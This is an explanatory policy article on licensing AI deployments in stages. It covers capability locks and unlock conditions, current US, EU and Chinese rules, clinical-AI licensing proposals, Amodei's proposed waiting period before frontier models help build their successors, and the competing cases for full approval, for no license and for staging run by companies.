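# Licensing AI deployments in stages that restrict which capabilities may be enabled

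## What a staged license is and what it would restrict

A staged license is official permission to deploy an artificial intelligence (AI) system, which means making it available to people outside the company that built it. The permission starts out restricted and widens when the developer meets set conditions. Two well-known precedents are graduated driver licensing and conditional drug approval. Graduated licensing takes new drivers through supervised, restricted and full licenses. Conditional approval lets a company sell a drug on early evidence but requires it to complete a confirmatory study afterward, which tests whether the drug helps patients.

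Regulators already approve a few narrow AI systems in stages, including self-driving cars and software that prescribes medicines. For general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding tools, staged licensing is still mostly a proposal.

### The parts of a staged license

A license is permission that someone must have before acting, which goes further than a duty to inform the government. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for governing the most advanced models, describes how a government could move from requiring notice to requiring a license. At first, a company would only have to notify the government that it plans a large training run, the long computation that produces a model. Later, it would also have to submit a structured case that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually, a regulator might have to approve the run before it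 begins, and only at that stage would the company need a license. The proposal concerns training, but a government could take the same steps for deployment.

A stage is one period of a staged license, with its own restrictions and its own level of human review. A capability is a kind of task that a system can do, such as finding software flaws, whether or not users are allowed to use it for that. For example, a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it. A capability lock is any measure that keeps people from using a capability. Some locks act on the model, such as training it to refuse. Others act on the service around the model, such as a safety classifier, which is a separate AI system that detects risky requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. A lock can also act on the user's access, such as by withholding a permission from an account.

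An unlock condition is the evidence or event required to lift a restriction, such as a test result, a year without a serious incident, or a finished study. The default rule determines whether permission continues, permission expires, or the capability stays locked if the evidence never arrives.

The default rule, which determines whether a capability is available before the developer supplies evidence, may well decide whether the license has any force. If a regulator opens a capability first and the developer owes the evidence afterward, a developer who does nothing keeps the capability in use unless the permission has an expiry date. If the evidence must come first, doing nothing leaves the capability locked, so the developer has a reason to hurry. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which sorts AI systems into tiers of access, takes the stricter approach. A system that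 has not yet demonstrated its safety gets the narrowest access within its tier, or goes provisionally into the next tier up until the evidence comes in. The same applies to a system whose safeguards turn out to be removable.

### Four things a stage can limit

An invented example helps here. A company wants to sell a software agent, meaning an AI system that carries out tasks of many steps using tools, to firms that run payment systems. At first the agent may only read a firm's code and answer questions about it. Later it may propose changes, and later still it may deploy them, which in a programmer's sense of the word means putting them live on the firm's running systems. A regulator could write the license like this (every number is made up):

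| | Reading | Proposing | Deploying |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tasks** | Read code and answer questions | Also draft changes | Also put changes live |
| **Users** | 20 vetted firms | Any firm with a named security officer | Any firm that can undo a change within minutes |
| **People served** | 500 engineers | 20,000 engineers | No cap |
| **Supervision** | An engineer checks each answer before acting on it | An engineer approves each change | Engineers check a weekly sample |
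| **Unlock condition for the next stage** | Six months without a leak of a firm's code | Outside testers cannot get the agent to slip a harmful change past review | None |

The limit on tasks is what makes this a license about capabilities. Locking deployment is simple in this case, since the company can withhold the password to the live servers. But the reading stage allows more than it seems to. An agent that understands code well can also find flaws in it, and a dishonest user could ask for a list of them to attack. A license that mentions only reading and deploying, which are permissions to act on a system, would allow flaw-finding from the first day. A regulator worried about cyberattacks would have to name flaw-finding as a capability and lock it separately, which is much harder than withholding a password.

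Some commercial products already limit who may use an AI system. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models while they run, describes cloud platforms that open a model only to identified customers, under documented terms. The platforms can grant access to a whole organization, one project or a single software key, and they set thresholds for moving up a tier and procedures for taking access away. Google's Vertex AI, for instance, requires an explicit consent step for some advanced models. A trusted access program uses the same controls to give vetted users capabilities that are unavailable to everyone else. In the example, a bank's own security team might be allowed to use the model to find flaws, while it would refuse the same request from ordinary customers.

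Capping the number of people served limits the damage from undiscovered faults, but it also limits how much anyone learns. If the agent makes a ruinous mistake once in 10,000 jobs, a stage that covers 1,000 jobs has about a 90% chance of finishing without one. A clean record at small scale is therefore weak evidence about rare failures, and an unlock condition that counts only incidents may open the next stage too readily.

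Medical proposals rely on supervision more than any other limit. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) proposes that a system begin by recommending and prioritizing, while a human reviews every output. If there is convincing evidence that the system is safe and stable, it may take some actions directly in clearly defined cases, still under supervision and without full autonomy. Each level is supposed to define exactly what the system is "permitted to do at this level of evidence."

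A regulator could change each of the four limits separately. For example, it could keep the coding agent at the proposing stage permanently but let it grow from 20 firms to 2,000, which would expand its reach without unlocking any capability. But the limits also depend on each other. If a firm writes a script that accepts every change the agent proposes, the agent is in practice deploying its own code, even though the list of permitted tasks has not changed. A limit on tasks therefore needs a matching rule on supervision.

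### Tiers, one-time approvals and company frameworks

Risk tiers superficially resemble staged licenses. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, define them as categories of expected harm that specify in advance which safeguards apply at each level. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which sorts systems largely by use: it bans some uses, such as social scoring, attaches heavy duties to others, such as screening job applicants, and imposes few or no duties on most of the rest. Under the Act, a company cannot move its system to a lighter tier through good conduct, so a hiring tool with a clean five-year record is still classed as high-risk.

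For general-purpose models, the EU's Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, comes somewhat closer. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by an organization that evaluates AI models, quotes the relevant measure. Signatories must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A model needs more safeguards as it becomes more capable, whereas under a staged license, restrictions are lifted because people know more about the model, which may itself be unchanged.

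One-time approval does require permission first. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes "approval regulation", in which companies must demonstrate safety through extensive testing before a regulator lets them market a product, and takes the American aviation, drug and nuclear regulators as models. A single decision covers the whole product. The maker of the coding agent would have to wait until it could show that letting the agent deploy code was safe, even if the evidence on reading code had been available for a year. Or it could seek approval for a read-only version and start over for the next one. A staged license sets out at the start how the agent can move from reading code to deploying it.

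The safety frameworks that companies write for themselves are the closest in substance to a staged license. METR's comparison covers twelve companies as of December 2025. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk without new safeguards, and a slightly different group of nine states conditions for halting deployment. OpenAI, for example, commits not to deploy a model that reaches its "High" threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks. This is effectively an unlock condition, but the company both writes it and judges whether it has been met. All twelve policies also provide for their own revision.

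Staged release also differs from a staged license, despite the similar name. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) suggests that developers first publish research papers and a system's general design, then offer access over the internet, and only then release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. A developer who does this is being careful, but no official can stop it from releasing the weights.

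### What the law requires now

No country appears to require a staged license for general-purpose models. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026. About a fifth had relatively stable arrangements in the category of risk mitigation, permission constraints and deployment control. Any country with staged licenses would presumably be among them, but the category also covers many other measures, and the assessment did not look specifically for licenses.

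In the United States, three states have laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable level of their time. New York and Illinois set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training, and reserve the heavier duties for developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups all three laws under transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. That list does not include permission to deploy, and the texts of the laws do not require it.

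California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of the law known as SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. They must also publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with" its deployment, so a company can release the model and the report at the same time, and no official has to read anything first. The report must list any general restrictions on how people may use the model, but the section doesn't require developers to impose any particular restriction. Elsewhere, SB 53 sets up reporting of critical safety incidents and protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains.

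The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in force from January 1, 2027, has similar duties and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. It also bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This requirement resembles a license, but the Act has no step at which an official approves or refuses a model. The disclosure statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, and the penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day.

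The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* introduces an almost identical filing duty on the same date. From 2028 it adds the published framework and a yearly independent audit, which no other state requires, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law's framework and transparency rules, but no release has to wait for the audit.

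These laws could still give a company's own stages some legal weight. New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million the first time it fails to comply with its own framework, and up to $3 million each time after that. A company that wrote stages into its framework could therefore be fined for skipping one. It could also rewrite the framework if it published the new version and a justification within thirty days.

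The Trump administration has a framework for AI models, which it had not published as of mid-October. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, treats the framework as licensing in practice. The United Kingdom has so far declined to legislate. Its business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, argued in December 2026 that a national AI law could cut Britain off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*).

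China comes closest to requiring permission. Its interim measures on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services for the public in mainland China, but not to internal research and use (*An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*, 2026). Under Article 17, providers of services that could sway public opinion or mobilize people must register their models and pass a security assessment before release (*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025). Companies file well ahead. For example, the Chinese developer DeepSeek first appears in the register in June 2024, seven months before the launch that made it famous (*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, 2026). The regulator can take down public services that have not been filed (Chambers' legal guide *Cybersecurity 2026*, 2026).

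The system is also large. By October 31, 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed filing, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's notice *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 applications that use an already filed model had completed a lighter registration with local offices.

For a public chatbot, then, Chinese filing works much like a license. But it is a single step that does not enable a model's capabilities one at a time, and much of it concerns content and data. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists lawful training data and output consistent with "core socialist values" among the requirements. The closest thing to a stage is a rule for AI companions, services that imitate a human partner in conversation. Chambers reports that these must undergo a security assessment once they reach thresholds such as one million registered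 users. That rule adds a check based on the number of users but does not change which tasks the service may perform.

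## The case for licensing AI in stages

Licensing frontier models has been debated since at least 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, listed licenses among the ways a government could enforce safety standards on the most capable models. The paper proposed that a risk assessment determine how a company deploys a model, with deployment under safeguards as an option between unrestricted release and no release. A staged license adds conditions for lifting those safeguards.

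### Learning from limited use

A company can learn a lot about a medical chatbot before any patient uses it by testing it on exam questions and old cases and by paying doctors to look for faults. But these tests can't show how a tired nurse on a night shift will read the warnings, or which symptoms patients will leave out. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* lists faults that a good average score can hide. A system may make its few errors in the most dangerous cases, raise so many false alarms that the people checking it can't keep up, or give the doctor its answers at the wrong moment. Some of these faults show up only once the system is in everyday use.

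The Cicero Institute's *AI Medical Services Act Model Bill* (2026), a draft law that the advocacy group offers to American states, makes the strongest form of the claim, that medical innovation "has never occurred by freezing practice until certainty exists." This is too sweeping as history, since regulators keep most new drugs off the market until companies have finished large trials. But those trials are a kind of limited use, on patients who agreed to take part, so they partly support the claim.

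The claim applies only partly to general-purpose models. Before a model is released, testers can check whether it can write working attack code by asking it to. They can't easily learn from such tests how many real users will try to get attack code, or how many will get around the refusals. So a regulator has reason to demand evidence about capabilities before the first stage and leave evidence about use for later.

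If some evidence about an AI system can only come from using it, supporters of staged licensing want as few people as possible exposed while that evidence is collected. A fault that would hurt 10,000 people in general use might hurt 100 in a trial. This argument depends on two assumptions that don't hold for some AI systems.

Licensing in stages depends on the company being able to restrict access again after a release. A developer that hosts a model on its own computers can watch how people use it, slow them down or cut them off. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* points out that a developer that publishes the weights loses all of these powers over every downloaded copy. The paper cites researchers who removed the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, an older open model from Meta, for under $200. If the first stage allowed a developer to publish the weights, later stages could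 in effect no longer restrict how people use the model.

For a cap on users to work, the harm also has to grow with the number of users, which is roughly true of bad medical advice. But with help building a biological weapon, one user out of a hundred could be enough to cause the harm. A cap protects hardly anyone in such cases, so the regulator would have to lock the capability itself and rely on laboratory evidence.

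Supporters also expect that keeping a capability locked until the evidence arrives will give the developer a reason to produce it quickly. The developer has the engineers, the money and most of the data, while a regulator without this leverage might have to pay for the study itself. But the incentive depends on how much the locked capability is worth to the developer, and a company that earns nearly all its revenue from the first stage may never seek approval for the second. The developer also has an incentive to produce evidence that will win approval, which may not be accurate.

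The last part of the case concerns the regulator's own mistakes. With a single yes-or-no decision on an uncertain system, an official has to choose which mistake to risk. Saying yes exposes everyone to whatever the tests missed. Saying no denies people a system that may be good, and it also cuts off the evidence from use that could have shown the refusal to be wrong. General-purpose models make the choice worse, because refusing a model over its riskiest task also denies people thousands of harmless ones. (People who prefer full approval, or no license at all, dispute the premise that officials should be choosing in the first place.)

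### What a small trial is worth

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much harm a trial can prevent, and its drawbacks. Suppose a new system has a 10% chance of being dangerous. In full use, a dangerous system does 1,000 units of harm a month for three months before anyone notices and withdraws it. A unit can be any common measure of harms and benefits, such as a million dollars. If the regulator allows full use at once, the expected harm is 10% of 3,000, or 300 units.

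Now suppose the regulator first allows a three-month trial at 1% of full use. A dangerous system does 30 units of harm in the trial, which adds 10% × 30 = 3 units to the expected harm. The trial has an 80% chance of detecting a dangerous system. If the system goes undetected, it goes into full use and does 3,000 units of harm before anyone stops it, which adds 10% × 20% × 3,000 = 60 units. The total expected harm is 63 units, 237 fewer than without the trial.

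During the three-month trial, the public gets 1% of the benefit of full use and loses the other 99%, or 2.97 months' worth. Dividing 237 by 2.97 gives about 80, so staging is better if a month of full use is worth less than about 80 units. If it is worth more, the regulator does better to allow full use from the start.

The result depends heavily on how often the trial catches a dangerous system:

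| Chance that the trial catches a dangerous system | Expected harm with the trial | Staging pays if a month of full use is worth less than |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 18 units | 95 units |
| 80% | 63 units | 80 units |
| 50% | 153 units | 49 units |
| 20% | 243 units | 19 units |
| 1% | 300 units | 0 units |

Even a perfect trial wouldn't justify staging if full use were worth more than 100 units a month, the expected monthly harm of releasing the system untested (10% of 1,000). On these numbers, staging makes sense only for a system whose expected harm in its first months exceeds its benefit, which is a reason to lock a few worrying capabilities and leave ordinary software alone. The threshold rises a lot if faults are hard to spot in general use. If it took a year to notice a dangerous system in full use, but a closely watched trial still caught 80% of such systems in three months, staging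 would be worthwhile as long as full use were worth less than about 322 units a month.

A regulator can't just choose the 80%, because it depends on how the harm is spread. Suppose the 1,000 units come from ten separate accidents a month, each causing 100 units of harm. At 1% of use, a three-month trial would see 0.3 accidents on average. If accidents happen independently, the chance of seeing at least one is about 26%, and the break-even point falls to about 25 units. Running the trial at 5% of use raises the expected harm during the trial from 3 units to 15, but the chance of seeing an accident rises to about 78%, and the break-even point goes back up to about 77 units. So for fairly rare accidents, the 1% trial is worse even though it looks more cautious. If all the harm comes from one disaster a month, the 1% trial has only a 3% chance of catching it and is worth almost nothing.

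The calculations also assume that every safe system passes. If the trial instead wrongly rejects 5% of safe systems, each of which would have been useful for another two years, the break-even point in the original example drops from 80 units to about 59.

### Licensing software like a doctor

Doctors already work under something close to a staged license, treating patients under supervision as residents and practicing more freely once qualified. *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar and Stern, 2025) explores treating clinical AI the same way. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools as medical devices, most of them for one narrow task, and a model that works across many fields of medicine fits that system badly. Responsibility is also hard to assign. According to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, one company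 may build the model, another may adapt it, and others may attach plug-ins.

Under the proposal, a system would first have to pass tests in each competence its developer claims, the equivalent of a doctor's board exams. It would then go through a supervised "residency" at accredited health systems. The license would list the functions the system may perform, such as interpreting images, along with the patients it may serve and how much autonomy it has for each function. Hospitals would choose which licensed functions to allow and could switch off a model that missed their quality thresholds.

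A licensing board could also narrow a system's license. Developers would rerun updated tests every year and report clinical results to the board, which could put a system on probation, require a patch, or suspend or revoke the license. Bressman and colleagues would ideally like a new federal board to oversee this process. The FDA could keep assessing products before they reach the market, which would spare developers from applying to 50 states, and state medical boards could handle discipline.

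Trang (2025) writes in *FDA approval for AI isn’t working. What about medical licenses instead?* that the developer would get the license for its base model. This doesn't resolve the worry about adapted models, since the version a hospital uses may not be the version that took the exam. Local vetting would catch some of the differences if the hospital has people who know what to look for.

Under the scheme's restricted license, the supervising clinician and the institution are liable for errors. As the system gains autonomy, liability moves to the developer. This gives the developer a reason to seek more autonomy for its system only when it trusts the product. But a developer could also avoid that liability by staying at the supervised stage indefinitely, selling a system that in practice works alone while a busy doctor clicks "approve" and remains liable for its errors.

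In *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*, an editorial published alongside the proposal, Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) call the proposal a "clever thought experiment" and are mostly sympathetic. They agree that models can make errors resembling a clinician's gaps in knowledge or lapses of judgment, and they like the idea of supervising some tasks more closely than others. But they think a central regulator would probably still have to assess each model's particular dangers before deployment, and that nobody has settled who should take responsibility for treatment generated by an AI system. They also wonder whether anyone could build a licensing body with enough expertise in AI.

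The doubt about expertise is the hardest to answer. A board can learn a lot about a human candidate from an exam, because people who pass it tend to share much other knowledge and common sense. A model can pass the same exam and still fail at something no doctor would get wrong, so the board would need to know which unusual failures to test for.

Alon Bergman, Zeke Emanuel and Bob Wachter endorsed staged licensing in a later article. Penn LDI reports that they consider licensing particularly important for clinical systems that set their own goals and carry out plans without supervision.

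The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a later model bill from the same group, puts a similar idea into statutory language. It combines three license classes with four levels of autonomy, L0 to L3, and creates a two-year provisional license. This approach somewhat resembles Utah's prescribing pilots. Patients would have to expressly acknowledge that they are dealing with an autonomous provider. The January version also requires insurance equivalent to malpractice cover, which would at least give injured patients someone to claim from while fault is in dispute.

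The bill guarantees a final decision within 90 days of a complete application. Supporters of staging need some rule like this, because locking a capability motivates a developer to produce good evidence only if that evidence gets a prompt answer. But an understaffed agency might approve a weak application to meet the deadline.

### Earning autonomy, and earning access

The staged autonomy framework in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* starts one stage before the AI makes recommendations. At this lowest level, the AI assistant only compares the output of a conventional rule-based system with the patient's circumstances and flags anything that doesn't fit. This yields evidence at very little risk, since the assistant takes no clinical action, but it can't show what happens when doctors start relying on the assistant's advice.

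The conditions for moving up are loosely worded. A system needs "confirmed reliability" to make recommendations and "convincing evidence" to act directly, and a regulator would have to turn both phrases into numbers. The paper offers partial guidance from the science of measurement, where instruments must be calibrated and their uncertainty stated. It also stresses that some errors matter more than others. Being right 99% of the time is weak grounds for moving an assistant up a stage if the remaining 1% consists of missed strokes.

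Evidence from the supervised level also has a weakness, because a recommendation's wording can sway the reviewers. The paper cites research in which both patients and clinicians overrated confident, well-phrased answers. If reviewers approve 98% of a system's recommendations, an unlock condition based on approval rates would count the approvals that reflect good phrasing as well as those that reflect good advice.

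The access tiers in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* work differently, because they mainly govern who may use a system. Tier 1 is for learning, Tier 2 for research and development, and Tier 3 for frontier systems, which only vetted organizations may use. An assessor rates a system on capability, autonomy, the field it will work in, and its intended use and safety record. The highest rating decides the tier, so a developer can't get a powerful agent into Tier 1 by describing it as a tutor.

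Safety evidence can widen access within a tier. The assessor considers the system's results on tests for dangerous capabilities, whether its safeguards survive deliberate attempts to train them away, and its history of incidents. But a good record cannot move a frontier system into a tier below the one its capabilities require. The tiered model therefore applies staging only in part. Under it, an independent body would certify the tiers.

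### A wait before a model helps build the next

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which a company uses AI models internally to build better ones.

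Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes Amodei's proposal for a waiting period. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially. The waiting period is a middle course between banning all AI help with AI research, which Amodei considers unworkable because AI already helps with routine parts of it, and letting models build their successors without human understanding, which he considers dangerous.

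Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that its staff may still use the new model for safety and security work during that time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) contrasts the 14 days with the longer period Amodei recommends for everyone and attributes the gap to competitive and investor pressure. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer badly inadequate, comparing it to slowing a car from 90 to 85 kilometers an hour near a cliff in thick fog.

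Lifland estimates that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delay is modest because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both estimates come from models by the same group, the AI Futures Project, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between independent estimates would be. Gould and Bostock also point out that Amodei had spoken of the benefits of gaining "an extra year or two", which this wait would not provide.

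What people learn during the wait matters more for a staged license than the wait itself. As Amodei describes it, the lock opens on a set date, so a developer only has to wait. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests tying the wait more closely to testing. The developer would file a digital fingerprint of the model's exact weights with an auditor, and could then use that version only for safety testing until the period ended. The wait might start at 10 days and grow to 90, because some problems take longer to surface, such as those that appear when many agents work together or over long tasks. The auditor could release a version early to deal with an emergency.

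Amodei's other principles would supply more of what the wait lacks. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and the government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. He also favors blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, which is much closer than the wait to an unlock condition based on evidence. Lifland supports the blocking power but expects disputes over judgment calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. Lifland would rather slow the field by capping the computing power that companies use for AI research.

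## The case for full approval, for no license, and for staging run by companies

A staged license is a compromise, and people reject it for different reasons. Some want developers to show that the whole system is safe before every release. Others want no license at all. Many people in the industry like stages but want developers to run them, with the government testing models but not issuing permits.

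### Full approval before release

The case for full approval starts from the danger that a trial on the public will itself cause harm that nobody can undo. A regulator can withdraw a bad medical chatbot and order compensation for patients, but it can't withdraw a virus that has begun to spread or model weights that thieves have copied.

An example with invented numbers shows why capping the number of users helps little. Suppose a million people want to use a model, 50 of them would use it to attempt a biological attack, and any such attempt would succeed. If a regulator admits 1% of applicants at random, it has about a 40% chance of admitting at least one of the 50. The cap removes 99% of the users and most of the benefit, but only about 60% of the risk.

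Most people who want full approval have the FDA in mind. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) explains why that kind of regime has power over companies. Because the regulator usually sets a higher standard than a company would set for itself, the company tests more and follows the regulator's methods more closely. Drug companies also earn most from their newest products, so even a profitable one has to stay on good terms with the agency that will judge its next drug. AI companies would probably feel the same pressure because they often replace their best models.

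Companies are under less pressure to complete safety and effectiveness studies once they may sell a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Supporters of full approval can cite this finding as a reason to require all the evidence before release.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would require permission even earlier. It would turn national AI safety institutes into regulators that issue three kinds of license. Developers would need a license for any training run above 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in New York and Illinois, and would have to present plans for reducing risks and shutting the system down. Data centers capable of more than 10^17 operations a second would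 also need a license. At that speed, a run of 10^25 operations would take more than three years, so the rule would cover fairly small centers. Developers who build applications on a licensed model would need a third kind of license, with automatic approval if the application adds no significant capability.

The group would also ban some things outright, even for models below the thresholds. It would prohibit AI systems from surpassing human intelligence in general tasks, escaping their designated environments or improving other AI systems. It would also prohibit anyone from developing or deploying a system without a robust argument that it won't use its dangerous capabilities. The regulator could revoke an offender's licenses, delete its systems and pursue it criminally. Most of these bans include no condition for lifting them, whereas a staged license would keep a capability locked only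 until evidence supported enabling it.

ControlAI wants developers to need permission before they train a model, because a model can do harm before its release. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, gives the example of another country stealing a model, still in training, from a poorly secured computing cluster. Drugs rarely pose this problem because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, a failed drug sits on a shelf and hardly anyone tries to steal it. A license that covers only deployment would not address such a theft. As a partial remedy, Smith suggests that the regulator could refuse permission to deploy any model whose developer had trained it carelessly.

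Another argument is from precedent. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) calls for treating AI like other high-impact industries, with legally binding safety standards that companies would compete to meet. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, thinks the present race rewards companies for cutting corners. But binding standards don't always require prior approval. American carmakers certify their own cars, while airliners need a government certificate for their design before they can carry passengers. The institute has also explicitly backed licensing, according to Carpenter and Ezell, who cite a 2023 letter it wrote with the youth group Encode Justice.

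Carpenter and Ezell themselves doubt that the drug model suits frontier AI, at least for now. A drug is a fixed molecule, but anyone who gets hold of a model can train it further or connect it to other software, and it is hard to say when the result counts as a new product. Drug regulators also know which harms to look for. They can count cases of liver damage among thousands of patients and estimate how common it is. Nobody has a comparable list of harms for AI, and testers tend to examine the scenarios they have already imagined. Stress tests of American mortgage finance missed the danger before the 2008 financial crisis because they didn't include a severe enough fall in house prices. AI developers also face far less inspection than American banks, for which US agencies employ more than 60,000 examiners.

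These doubts count against staged licenses too. Carpenter and Ezell's definition of approval regulation lets a regulator approve "part or all" of what a company wants to do next, so it covers staged licenses. Each stage needs a clearly defined product, informative tests and capable inspectors.

American drug law developed in steps. A 1906 act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from sale, but the law did not require review before sale until the 1930s or proof of effectiveness until 1962. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn from lighter rules for AI in the same way. But they also warn that the worst harms might arrive while regulators were still learning, and leave conditions that are hard to escape.

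Supporters of staged licenses can accept much of this. For irreversible harms, they would use a lock instead of a cap, open it only to vetted users, and leave harmless tasks available. They can also point out that full approval releases the system to everyone at once, based on tests that are still immature. Drugs at least go through phased trials before approval, first for basic toxicity and later in patients.

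But the patients in those trials volunteered, and side effects mostly affect only the person who took the drug. People whose hospital loses its records in an AI-assisted cyberattack never agreed to take part. The supporters' answer also depends on the lock. If users can get around it, a first stage that was supposed to exclude help with biological weapons is in practice a full release. Full approval is therefore the stronger position for any system with a catastrophic capability that its developer can't reliably lock, though the case for it is much weaker for software that prescribes acne cream.

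### No license

Opponents of licensing first argue that delay does harm. While a useful capability stays locked, people go without it, and usually nobody can name the patients or customers who would have benefited. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give the example of resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers.

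The next objection is that licenses favor large companies. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to its own advantage. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big labs can absorb the fixed costs, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the many small custom models businesses now use could not cover them.

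Fixed compliance costs do weigh more heavily on small companies. If testing, lawyers and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2% of it on them, and a company with $50 million spends 40%. Staging also takes time, and a startup with cash for 18 months can't wait through a two-year stage. But staging can also help small companies, because the first stage lets them start selling on modest evidence. Full approval would make them pay for all the evidence before they earned anything.

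Legislators can exempt small companies, as New York and Illinois do from their heavier duties. That removes much of Sacks's objection, but it could also exempt dangerous small models. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those that people can download and customize until few safeguards remain. No threshold can cover every dangerous model without also burdening some startups.

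People who favor regulation worry about capture too. *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* (Noah, 2026), an article in the left-leaning *New Republic*, criticizes Trump for saying that AI needs no regulation and also warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Sacks and Noah both distrust rules that the leading companies helped to design, but only Sacks concludes that the government should have no approval process. Companies can also ask for a good rule for selfish reasons, so legislators still have to examine what the rule would do.

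Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of approval. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks told the two companies to slow down if they wished, but to stop seeking an approval process that would supersede liability and to stop asking for relief from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". One advantage of liability is that a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to prevent even faults that no regulator thought of. Another is that the company can release a harmless product without asking anyone.

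Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds the company's value. A developer worth $10 billion that causes $500 billion of damage can lose at most 2% of that amount. Liability also requires the victim to trace the harm to the product, which is hard after an anonymous cyberattack. Smith cites the severity of possible harms as a reason to license frontier models instead of relying on rules that apply only after harm occurs.

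A country can have both licensing and liability. Drugs need approval, and patients can still sue. Carpenter and Ezell observe that approval exists alongside other kinds of rules in many fields. Europe is about to combine the two for AI. From December 9, 2026, Constantin reports, it will treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, so a maker can owe damages without having been careless. The AI Act will still apply. A staged license would displace liability, as Sacks fears, only if legislators let companies use the license as a defense in court.

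Some opponents would regulate how people use AI rather than the models themselves, since the same model can draft a sermon or a fraudulent email. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, criticizes this approach at length. Its main example is a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that affects decisions about jobs, loans and similar matters. The bill defined these decisions so broadly that a small firm might have needed an assessment to advertise a job on social media. Rules on use also come too late for some dangers. If a model has learned to deceive people, the customer is poorly placed to notice and may be the one deceived.

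Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate large developers as companies, perhaps those that spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They take no position on how strict the rules should be, so a legislature could require a staged license for companies that meet their test. They think frontier AI resembles banking more than medicine. A drug company's conduct after it ships a pill rarely makes the pill more dangerous, but a careless bank can turn a safe product into a risky one overnight. If they are right, a company that passed a stage last year could make its system dangerous this year by neglecting its monitoring. A staged license would then need conditions on the company's conduct and a way to move a system back a stage.

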